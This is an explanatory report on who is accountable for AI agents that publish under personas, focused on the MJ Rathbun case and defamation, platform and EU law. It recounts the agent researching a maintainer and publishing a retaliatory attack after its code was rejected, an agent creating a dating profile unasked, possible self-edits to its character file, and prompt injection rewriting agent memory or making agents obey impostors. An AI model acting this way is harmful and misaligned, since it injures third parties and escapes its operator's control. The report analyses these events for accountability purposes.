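# Accountability for AI Agents That Publish and Trade Under Their Own Names

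## What an AI persona is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent told on Monday to find buyers for a set of prints may still be writing to strangers on Thursday. A February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, lists hours of autonomous work, email and shopping among the things agents already do. The term has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and counted a product as an agent only if it worked with little supervision, broke a broad goal into steps, changed things outside the conversation and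 coped with vague instructions.

Some agents also have a persona, meaning a lasting name, profile, voice and history that others see. Examples are MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, and the accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Readers, employers and buyers deal with the name, but it owns nothing and cannot appear in court, so an injured party has to look for a person or company behind it. Several people or companies may be involved, each having done only part of the work.

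### The parts of a persona

OpenClaw is a good example of how an AI persona is built, because most of its parts are text files that anyone can open. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released this free, open-source agent software in November 2025, at first under another name. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to Claude, GPT or another model, which does the reading and writing.

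An OpenClaw agent's character comes from a file called SOUL.md, which holds the persona's tone and boundaries, according to the project's documentation page *Agent workspace*. The same page says that IDENTITY.md holds the persona's name and AGENTS.md its working rules. The software gives the model these files at the start of every session. The standard version of SOUL.md, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An operator can replace all of it, and so can the agent, since the template includes an invitation to revise the file and a request to tell the user about any change.

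The model retains nothing between sessions, so MEMORY.md, which summarizes facts and decisions, and a set of daily logs preserve that information. These files and SOUL.md account for most of the agent's consistency from one session to the next.

The agent also needs a trigger to run when nobody is typing. Earlier versions of OpenClaw used a short checklist called HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page, the software prompted the model every 30 minutes by default to read the checklist and either act on it or reply with a fixed code, which the software discarded. The first item in the sample checklist is to scan the inboxes for anything urgent. The project has since retired the file. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page explains how its contents move into ordinary scheduled jobs, and the new default check also runs every 30 minutes. Studies from the first half of 2026 describe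 the older arrangement.

The remaining parts of a persona are its accounts. OpenClaw keeps logins in a separate folder from the persona files, in plain text according to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents. Anyone who copies them can post as the persona. Some operators add a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet, which lets the persona buy and sell. *ASTELD* also describes a less noticeable attack, prompt injection, in which someone gets the agent to read a text with hidden instructions. The instructions may cause the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md or MEMORY.md, and the change then lasts through every later session.

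In one experiment, a good deal of a persona's behaviour came from SOUL.md, a text that the operator writes or chooses to leave alone. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, about 400 sessions each, and changed one part at a time. With the model fixed, the average length of posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words across four different SOUL.md files. With the default files, it ranged only from 92 to 216 words across five models. An agent with a contrarian SOUL.md used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. The comparison probably overstates the size of SOUL.md's effect, because the researchers wrote four deliberately extreme characters, including one instructed to speak rarely, and tried each on a single agent.

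### Who controls what

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it instructions and can switch it off. A developer makes the model or the agent software, and the two often come from different developers. An agent host runs agents for its users and supplies their accounts, email or payment tools. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no agent host. The platform is the social network, marketplace or other site where the agent acts.

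| Party | Controls | Usually knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, memory, schedule, logins, choice of model | Who they are, what the agent is for, what its logs contain | The whole agent |
| Developer of the model | Training and built-in refusals | The customer's billing details and the text that reaches the model, if it rents the model out | Its own supply of the model |
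| Developer of the agent software | Default files and safety settings | Little about copies on users' machines | Nothing already running, as a rule |
| Agent host | The machine and any accounts it supplies | Billing details, activity on the machine | The agent, until the operator moves it elsewhere |
| Platform | The account, its reach, the site's rules | Sign-up details, internet addresses, posts | The account on that one site |

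Whether the developer rents the model out makes a large difference. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break a handful of OpenClaw agents, two running on Anthropic's Claude Opus and four on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic can cut off a customer, but an operator running a downloaded model on a private machine depends on no such supplier. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes every OpenClaw agent as having its SOUL.md file on the user's drive or virtual machine and its model either there too or on a supplier's computers. An investigator may therefore obtain the file without the model, or the model without the file.

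Commercial products divide control differently. With Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, the customer fills in templates, HubSpot runs the resulting agent, and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product, which neither the platform company nor the customer can fully control or see into. They found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied. They found no documented way to do so in four others, all of which can run unattended. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

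Outsiders can steer an agent too. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* page warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents sometimes obeyed people who had no authority over them, gave away sensitive information and accepted an impostor as their owner. A stranger who appears nowhere in the table can therefore cause an agent to act.

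### Help, imposture and unattended agents

Posts that look alike can have different origins. If a journalist drafts an article with a chatbot, reads it through and files it, she has written it with AI help. She chose to publish those words, so she is as accountable for them as if she had written them without the chatbot.

A person can also pose as an AI. An account on Moltbook must solve a puzzle to post, but 10a Labs (2026) notes in *When Agents Talk* that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a model, then post through the site's programming interface. The security firm counted two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. It also cites an estimate that people may be involved in most of the active accounts. Some of the startling posts attributed to AIs there may be a person's own words, and that person is responsible for them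 like any other author.

Other agents act without anyone reviewing each action. In February 2026 the computer science student Jack Luo said that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore sites for agents. He later found that it had opened a dating profile in his name and was screening matches, which he had not told it to do. Luo had chosen what the agent should do, but the software had in a sense made a different choice. Most of the hard questions about accountability concern cases like this one.

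How often an agent acts without human review depends on settings that few outsiders can see. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent send any message, email or post that the user requested, but tells it to ask before taking public actions that the user did not request. A stricter version, also on OpenClaw's site, tells the agent to ask before sending any email, tweet or public post. The model may not follow either set of instructions. An approval prompt would be more reliable, but on the default setting for a single trusted operator, the agent runs commands on its machine without one. *ASTELD* rates OpenClaw as designed for level 2 autonomy, but says users tend to run it at level 4.

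The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were less independent than that suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents kept asking for instructions even when their owners had told them to work alone. This was partly due to faulty software that OpenClaw has since updated, and models have improved a great deal since February. The finding is still a reason to check what the operator did in the hour before any given post.

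### Who can be found, who must explain, who must pay or stop

Accountability covers three demands, which different parties may meet. The first is that an outsider can learn which person or organisation is behind an act and reach them. The second is that somebody must explain the act, which requires both a duty to give reasons and access to the instructions, logs and memory files that contain them. The third is that somebody must compensate the injured party, take the post down or switch the agent off.

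A hypothetical case shows how little a label helps with any of these. An account named Tessa Marlow reviews restaurants on a social network, and its profile accurately begins "I am an AI". It falsely posts that a café poisoned eleven guests. The café's owner learns from the label only that she is dealing with software. She can't identify the operator, because the profile doesn't name one and the operator signed up with a throwaway email address. The reason for the post may be in SOUL.md, a memory file or a message that a rival café sent to the agent, but she can't access any of them. She also can't tell from the label whether the operator, the host or the network owes her damages. Even if she persuades the network to delete the account, the agent's schedule starts it again half an hour later, perhaps on another site.

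Even labeling an agent as an AI is far from standard practice. For 21 of the 30 products in the *AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI.

### Tool, employee or entity

Lawyers can fit such software into the law in three ways. The simplest is to treat it as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as its user's act. A Canadian tribunal came close to this in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused, and the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's words, as it was for everything else on its website.

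Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, retell the case and argue for treating AI agents like human ones. If an employee signs a contract in a company's name, the company has to honour it, and they want the same rule for software. Their opinion essay does not separate the two views, but the difference matters mainly when the software goes beyond what it was set up to do. A company can sometimes refuse a deal that its human agent had no authority to make, provided the other side had no good reason to believe the agent had that authority. An employer is also not liable for everything an employee does off the job. If AI agents are treated like employees, an operator might use both defences. The tool view gives no basis for them, because it recognises no second actor who could exceed its authority. An AI agent also differs from an employee, whom an injured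 party can sue personally and who has wages and a reputation to lose.

The remaining possibility is to treat the persona as a legal entity of its own, which would hold property, make contracts and owe debts as a company does. The danger, as Air Canada's argument shows, is that the operator keeps the profits and victims are left with a claim they cannot collect on, unless the entity has money and someone who must act for it.

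Some philosophers doubt that anyone behind a learning machine can fairly be blamed for what it does, an argument Andreas Matthias set out in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People ordinarily hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could know how it would behave and could control it. A machine that keeps learning in use comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict, so blaming either of them would be unjust, even though somebody has been harmed. The model inside an OpenClaw agent does not usually keep learning as it works, but the files around it change, which has much the same effect. *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, a set of seminar slides (Giessler, 2026), summarises a newer version of the argument by Luciano Floridi. In this version, the user wanted the goal but not the harm, the operator arranged the deployment but not the particular act,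 and the developer built the system but not this behaviour, so each bears some responsibility, but too little to be of use.

The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the agent. That person can know that an unsupervised agent with a publishing account may publish false statements without foreseeing any particular one, and is accountable for the decision to run it that way. The law has long made employers, and in many places the owners of animals, pay for harm they did not foresee in detail. Schneier and Sanders accept that if companies cannot profitably run AI lawyers or doctors once they have to pay for the mistakes, the companies can do without them.

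Research on OpenClaw personas mostly supports the reply. The operator's text shapes much of a persona's behaviour, and 10a Labs describes the accounts on Moltbook as closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. The reply is weaker when a stranger has used a prompt injection to rewrite the agent's memory. The operator chose to leave the memory files open to change, and a court might well hold the operator liable on that ground. But few people would call the operator a liar for what the agent then wrote, so there can still be a gap in blame when the operator is liable.

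## The matplotlib case and liability for harmful posts

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer programmer in a post after he rejected its code. The programmer and the agent's operator have both given long accounts of what happened, so the case is a good test of who is liable for an agent's posts.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library with around 130 million downloads a month that draws charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw and had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it. On 10 February, the agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three places. It measured a 36% reduction in the time the operation took, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18.

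Shambaugh closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib's maintainers want a human behind every new contribution because volunteers have to review them all. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile.

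The agent then searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that matplotlib had accepted a similar change of his with a 25% gain. It wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, ego and fear of competition, published them on its blog and posted the link under the closed request. In its log of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent filed this under "Counterattack" and included "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It published an apology on the same blog, also dated 11 February, but the attack stayed online.

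The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then had to retract its article on the story because it quoted Shambaugh using statements an AI had made up. *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, a page on the AI safety reference site Longterm Wiki, wrongly summarises the apology as a post about someone's frustrations with the charting library.

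### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published in part, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

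The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work, build a website and blog often. Later messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. On hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

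The agent's SOUL.md, the file that set its character, described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added, and the agent may have written them itself. Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file looked. It was a page of plain English, whereas people who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get past its safety training.

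Outsiders can check only some of this. GitHub's public records show the agent active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Shambaugh counted 59 hours of continuous operation, with the attack about eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly doing the posting. But the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point during that time, and nobody else has seen the private logs. The agent's blog carried a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled the blog too. The operator's statement also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". That sentence stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but a lawyer would still ask about the wording.

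Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He cites the speed of the research and the contrast between the agent's polished prose and the operator's misspellings as evidence that the agent acted alone. As evidence against this, he cites the operator's anonymity, the half-hearted apology and the fact that the agent kept running for six days. The programmer Willison (2026) thought at the time that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that an operator could just as easily have prompted it.

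If the operator ordered the attack, the law treats the post as the operator's own. Liability is harder to assign if the operator did not order it, which Shambaugh thinks is most likely.

### Publication and falsity

American defamation law varies by state, but the main elements are similar. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case about a chatbot, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the claimant, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. A claimant must usually also prove fault.

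Publication means only that the statement reached somebody other than its target. MJ Rathbun's operator supplied the accounts, told the agent to blog often and told it not to ask before responding to people. A court would probably treat someone who arranged all this as having published the post. Leaving the post up could also count as publication. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court let a woman sue a tavern owner who had heard about a message about her on the men's room wall and failed to remove it. An operator who knows about a defamatory post on the agent's own blog, and can delete it, is in much the same position.

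Proving that the post was false might be harder for Shambaugh than dealing with the agent's autonomy. American law protects opinions that do not imply false facts, and much of the attack consisted of opinions about his motives, such as that he was insecure and protecting his territory. Its central factual claim, that he had closed the request because an AI had submitted it, was broadly true. Shambaugh says the post also contained invented facts, and *Incident 1373* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, records that he disputed some of its claims. He would have to base his case on those statements and show that they damaged his reputation. The café owner in the earlier example would have a much easier case, because a report that eleven guests were poisoned is plainly a statement of fact.

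### Fault when nobody chose the words

The missing human author matters most in proving fault. Private people generally have to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care over the truth. Public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Shambaugh was probably a private person for this purpose. He was little known outside his field, and the US Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure through their own attack.

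To show negligence, Shambaugh would need to say what a careful operator would have done. There is no settled professional practice for running agents, but OpenClaw's default rule that an agent should ask before taking public actions nobody requested offers some guidance. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog, but had also told it to stop asking, and read none of its posts before they were published. The operator's best defense would be that the harm was hard to foresee. Blogging about bug fixes is not obviously dangerous, the configuration was mild, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. That defense was stronger in February 2026 than it is now, because anyone giving an agent the same freedom today can read about this case.

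If Shambaugh had been a senator, he would have had to prove actual malice, and the operator's neglect would have helped the defence, because someone who never reads a post cannot know that it is false. Recklessness, the other way to prove actual malice, requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth. Deliberately avoiding the truth can be enough, and a lawyer could argue that the operator's "dont ask me" was an example of this, but it looks more like not wanting to be bothered. The agent's logs might show that it had no source for a claim, but they would not show what any person knew.

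*The bot that bit back* (HIIG, 2026) uses the case to separate content responsibility, for a particular harmful statement, from system responsibility, for creating or running a system that can produce such statements. HIIG, a Berlin internet institute, thinks system responsibility may suit cases in which no human decided what the agent would say. System responsibility would also make the evidence easier to find. A court could look at which accounts the agent had, whether anyone approved its posts and how quickly the operator reacted to a complaint, instead of looking for a guilty mind that may never have existed.

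American claimants generally cannot avoid the free-speech limits of defamation law by suing over the same words under another name, such as negligence. Some European systems are more flexible about remedies. German courts, for example, can order someone to stop spreading a false statement without finding them at fault, although damages require more.

### The chatbot rulings

No one, including Shambaugh, is publicly known to have sued the operator of an autonomous agent over a defamatory post. The closest court decisions concern chatbots, and the defendants are the companies that run them.

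The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and after several failed attempts it invented one in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). The legal blogger Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, gives the court's grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen warnings about errors and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

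Few of these facts would help the operator of an agent that publishes. Riehl was one sceptical reader who established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, whereas MJ Rathbun's post was public and many readers believed it. A profile that identifies the author as an AI is also a weaker warning than ChatGPT's notices, which told users that its answers might be wrong.

The court's reasoning on negligence is more useful to operators. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to ABA Journal, the judge answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, OpenAI could not run a language model without being liable for every error, however much care it took. This is persuasive for a service that answers millions of private questions, since nobody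 could review each answer, but much less persuasive for one person with one blog, who can use an agent and still read each post before it goes up or have the agent save drafts.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also finds it awkward that the ruling relied on testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. A company of that size largely sets the standard by which courts will judge it. Smaller defendants may struggle to meet that standard, and a hobbyist with an agent would struggle even more.

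*Starbuck v. Google* had the opposite result in July 2026, though at a much earlier stage. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including false reports of sexual assault and a criminal record. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage she had to treat his allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. She also declined to rule out his theory that the chatbot had correctly reported a bias Google had built into it. Google had assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the decision does not establish that it can.

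Two parts of it are still relevant to agents. First, when the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. Second, a warning can help prove that state of mind. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, and that Google did nothing. If he can prove that the responsible staff knew about the false statements and let them continue, he will have evidence of actual malice that Walters lacked.

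A complaint therefore matters a good deal to an operator's liability. Shambaugh could complain only after the attack was published, so his complaint is not evidence of what the operator knew at the time of publication. The complaint would matter far more if the agent had repeated the same false claims afterward.

Another chatbot case may test the question of damage. In March 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI search summary that falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts, Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

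### Developers and Section 230

American websites rely heavily on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law. It prevents courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection covers only information from somebody else, and the law counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it.

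The legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* that a chatbot's answers are hard to describe as somebody else's information when the company's own model composes them. Google did not cite Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. According to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court in *Bouck v. Meta* similarly concluded that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its AI tools had generated the images and text of fraudulent ads. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that the court took the allegations as true and made no findings of fact.

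Losing this protection would not make a developer liable. The claimant would still have to prove each element, which is harder with agents than with chatbots. A model developer sends text to the operator's software, which publishes it under instructions the developer did not write. Here, several companies supplied models, and nobody has established which model wrote the attack. Shambaugh could not have warned the right company in advance, and a company that received a warning might have seen only a fragment of the agent's work. The makers of OpenClaw were even less directly involved, since they supplied the default files and the means to publish but did not write the post or choose its target.

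An operator might also invoke Section 230, which protects users as well as services, by arguing that the model's developer provided the words and the operator only passed them on. That argument would be hard to sustain for someone who wrote the agent's character file and told it to run a blog, because even partial responsibility for creating the post removes the protection.

### The sites that carry the posts

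GitHub is in a stronger legal position than either the operator or the developers. It hosted the agent's blog and comments but wrote none of them, which is the situation Section 230 covers. The protection normally continues after a complaint, so a victim in the United States cannot win damages from GitHub for ignoring one. GitHub can remove a post, and its terms make a human responsible for any machine account, but Section 230 does not require it to act.

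Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user has stored with it unless the host knows about the material and fails to act promptly. A complaint can give the host that knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. A complaint about a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction might pass this test if a court record were attached, but a complaint about an accusation of "gatekeeping" probably would not.

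The exemption covers material that a user provides, so a platform that publishes its own AI's output has a weak claim to it. The exemption does not protect the operator who publishes the post. National law determines whether the post is defamatory and what the victim can recover.

HIIG's article also discusses the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The article counts OpenClaw agents among these models, which is questionable because OpenClaw has no model of its own. The duty may apply to the company whose model the agent uses, but it doesn't give a person in Shambaugh's position a claim for damages.

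### California's AB 316

In a GitHub comment preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026), MJ Rathbun argued that its operator bore less responsibility because the instruction to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the attack. A court would more likely count the lack of earlier instructions against the operator. But California's legislators were worried enough about the broader argument, that the AI did it and not the person, to ban it as a defence.

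California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, so it covers hobbyists as well as companies. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The ban is narrow, so defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, and California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records the September 2025 amendments that clarified it would not. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, as California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains. The Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the banned argument, and it cited Air Canada's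 failed attempt as an example.

Suppose the café in the earlier example is in California and its owner finds the operator of Tessa Marlow. The operator could not use the defense that Tessa had decided on her own to write about poisoned guests. But the operator could show that a rival café had sent the agent hidden instructions, and could argue that nobody would have expected a restaurant reviewer to invent a poisoning. The café's owner would still have to prove that the report was false, that the operator was at fault, and that the report harmed her.

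The barred argument, "The agent acted by itself," is close to the permitted one, "I could not have known that it would do this," and both may rest on the same logs. But an operator who makes the second argument can be asked what they should have expected, and a careless operator may find that hard to answer. AB 316 also matters only where California law applies. Shambaugh has found clues to where MJ Rathbun's operator lives but has chosen not to publish them.

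### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of fault. This could help victims of agents, but the directive compensates only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

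The directive does not list damage to reputation among the harms it covers. Its introductory text adds that purely financial losses and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it, so the café could not recover the income from its lost bookings. Someone who developed diagnosed depression after an agent's attack might have a claim, but would need to show that a defect in the product had caused it. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude some agent software entirely. It leaves national defamation law in place, so most victims of a false post will have to rely on that.

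### Should operators pay without fault?

Shambaugh wants the law to make operators liable and to make it possible to trace an agent to its owner. The strongest version would be strict liability, under which an operator whose agent defames someone must pay damages, however careful the operator was. The operator chooses whether to run the agent and gets any benefit from it, while the victim has no say. The operator also holds the logs, so if liability depended on fault, victims would have to prove their case with evidence that the operator can delete. Strict liability would also remove the advantage that present law can give to operators who never look at what their agents publish.

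The objection to a stricter rule is that the cost would often fall on hobbyists. MJ Rathbun's operator was apparently one person with free software and a personality file that most readers would have found silly, not dangerous. A large company can insure itself, test its agents and hire lawyers. A student may have to pay for a post that a stranger provoked with hidden instructions. If the student has no money, the victim gets nothing even under the stricter rule. Some people would stop running useful agents, and others would try harder to stay anonymous.

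In the United States, a strict liability rule for operators would also have to get around *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the subject is of public concern. One way might be to persuade courts that an agent's output is not the operator's speech. English law has long been closer to strict liability. A claimant there need not prove that the author was careless, though the statement must have caused or be likely to cause serious harm.

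The hobbyist objection is strong against automatic liability for everything an agent might do, but weaker when the agent has a public account and permission to write about named people. A hobbyist can read a post before publication in a few minutes, without a legal department. American courts could achieve much of what supporters of strict liability want by treating failure to review a post as negligence. Operators who did check, or whose agents were hijacked by a stranger, would still have a defence.

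## AI bylines in journalism and science

Newspapers and scientific journals print authors' names partly so that readers know whom to hold responsible. An editor can ask a reporter for her notes, someone she has misquoted can ask her for a correction, and her employer can dismiss her. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) defines an author as someone who can answer for a text, even if they did not produce every word. He discusses the Danish entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who used AI while writing his autobiography and who, Denmark's culture minister concluded, had not written the book himself. By Bjerre's definition, Thorborg is still the author, provided he can defend what the book says. An AI that wrote the whole book would not be its author unless it could answer for the text.

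In the matplotlib case, Ars Technica's reporter apologised after the site published made-up quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, according to Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). The AI agent MJ Rathbun apologised too, but unlike the reporter, it had no job to lose. Slashdot also reports that the agent was soon blogging about a request that would force it to delete its criticism of Shambaugh or lose access to OpenRouter, which supplies models. Losing access would have penalised the operator rather than the agent, and the operator could have found another supplier.

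A human byline can also provide less accountability than readers expect. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a European journalist who attributed quotations invented by an AI to several people, including the article's writer. The journalist apologised, but the writer saw little accountability in blaming a chatbot. Accountability doesn't always require a byline, either. The Economist prints most of its articles without one, and readers who find a mistake write to the magazine, which has a named editor. An AI byline could work the same way if a publisher openly took responsibility for it.

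### Aria Bloom and other invented reporters

"Dr." Aria Bloom is a fictional reporter. The journalist Alberto Puliafito wrote about her in November 2026 for The Fix, a site that covers the European media business. By then she had lost the "Dr." in her web address and was called an "AI Research Agent". *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes Puliafito's complaint that there is still "nobody in the room" with "a name on the door", and that regulators have yet to work out who answers for such a reporter.

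The new label removes a false credential but, like Tessa Marlow's profile, gives readers no one to question. Whoever changed the label controls the byline and could have added an editor's name too. Anyone Bloom's articles defamed could sue the site's publisher, but most people who find a mistake about themselves want a correction, and they need an editor who replies to email to get one.

Some publishers invent human experts and never mention AI. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that Brown Brothers Media bought the space news site Space Daily and published articles under the name of an invented NASA engineer. The company belongs to three brothers who buy established news sites and fill them with AI-written articles, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026). The brothers say their sites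 get 50 million page views a month. An injured party would know whom to sue because the owners are identifiable. But an ordinary reader of Space Daily would not know there was anything to complain about, because a NASA engineer appeared to have written the article.

The Wire by Acutus went further and used software to do the reporting as well. Its automated system drafted and reviewed 94 articles that the site published from late December 2025 onward, Tom's Hardware reports. The system also sent bots with false names to ask real people for quotations. One of them, "Michael Chen", emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. AI-detection software classed 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Such scans are weak evidence, since Global Voices (2025), an international network of writers and translators, warns in its AI policy that no existing tool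 can reliably identify AI text. The site's own code is better evidence because it exposed parts of the editorial dashboard, including a field for giving the AI background material.

It is less clear who ran Acutus. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* reports that the president of a Republican public relations firm had promoted Acutus's articles, and that his firm works for a company whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president helps to finance. Futurism concedes that these connections are not conclusive, and two people in the same line of business may share a client. Calvin could read the code behind the email from "Michael Chen" and still not know who wanted his answers.

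People ran the personas in an Iranian influence campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, using ChatGPT as one of their tools. They used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Relabelling these seven journalists as AI agents, as happened to Bloom, would have misled readers further, because people had chosen the targets and the message. OpenAI could ban the accounts because the operators used its product. The outlets could have taken the simpler precaution of telephoning the contributors. Press Gazette, a British trade publication that keeps a running list of fake authors, notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch them before publication.

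### What newsrooms require

Many publishers have responded with written policies that keep people responsible. The Transmitter's *AI Editorial Policy* (2025) makes the staff of this neuroscience news site responsible for everything it publishes, including work that involved AI. Hunker, a home-design site, bans AI-written articles and requires a named human writer and a human editor for each piece. Publishers sometimes enforce such rules. Press Gazette reports that the Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT during editing.

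A policy can also assign responsibility for text that nobody read before publication. Poynter, an American journalism institute, offers newsrooms a *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) to adapt. The template makes journalists responsible for everything published, but it allows chatbot answers to go out without prior review if the tools have safeguards and editors monitor them regularly. Readers can complain to someone about such an answer, but that person may not have seen it before.

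RuntimeWire, a startup news site that openly uses AI to write its articles, says a human editor makes the final call. Ingram cites the site's figures for its first 11 weeks in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*. The AI wrote 71,796 stories and the site published 1,627 (2.3%), or about 930 drafts and 21 published articles a day. One editor could read 21 short articles a day with some care, but not 930, so software must be doing most of the selection. Whether the editor's final call is a meaningful check depends on how long the editor spends on each of the 21 articles and whether anyone phones a source.

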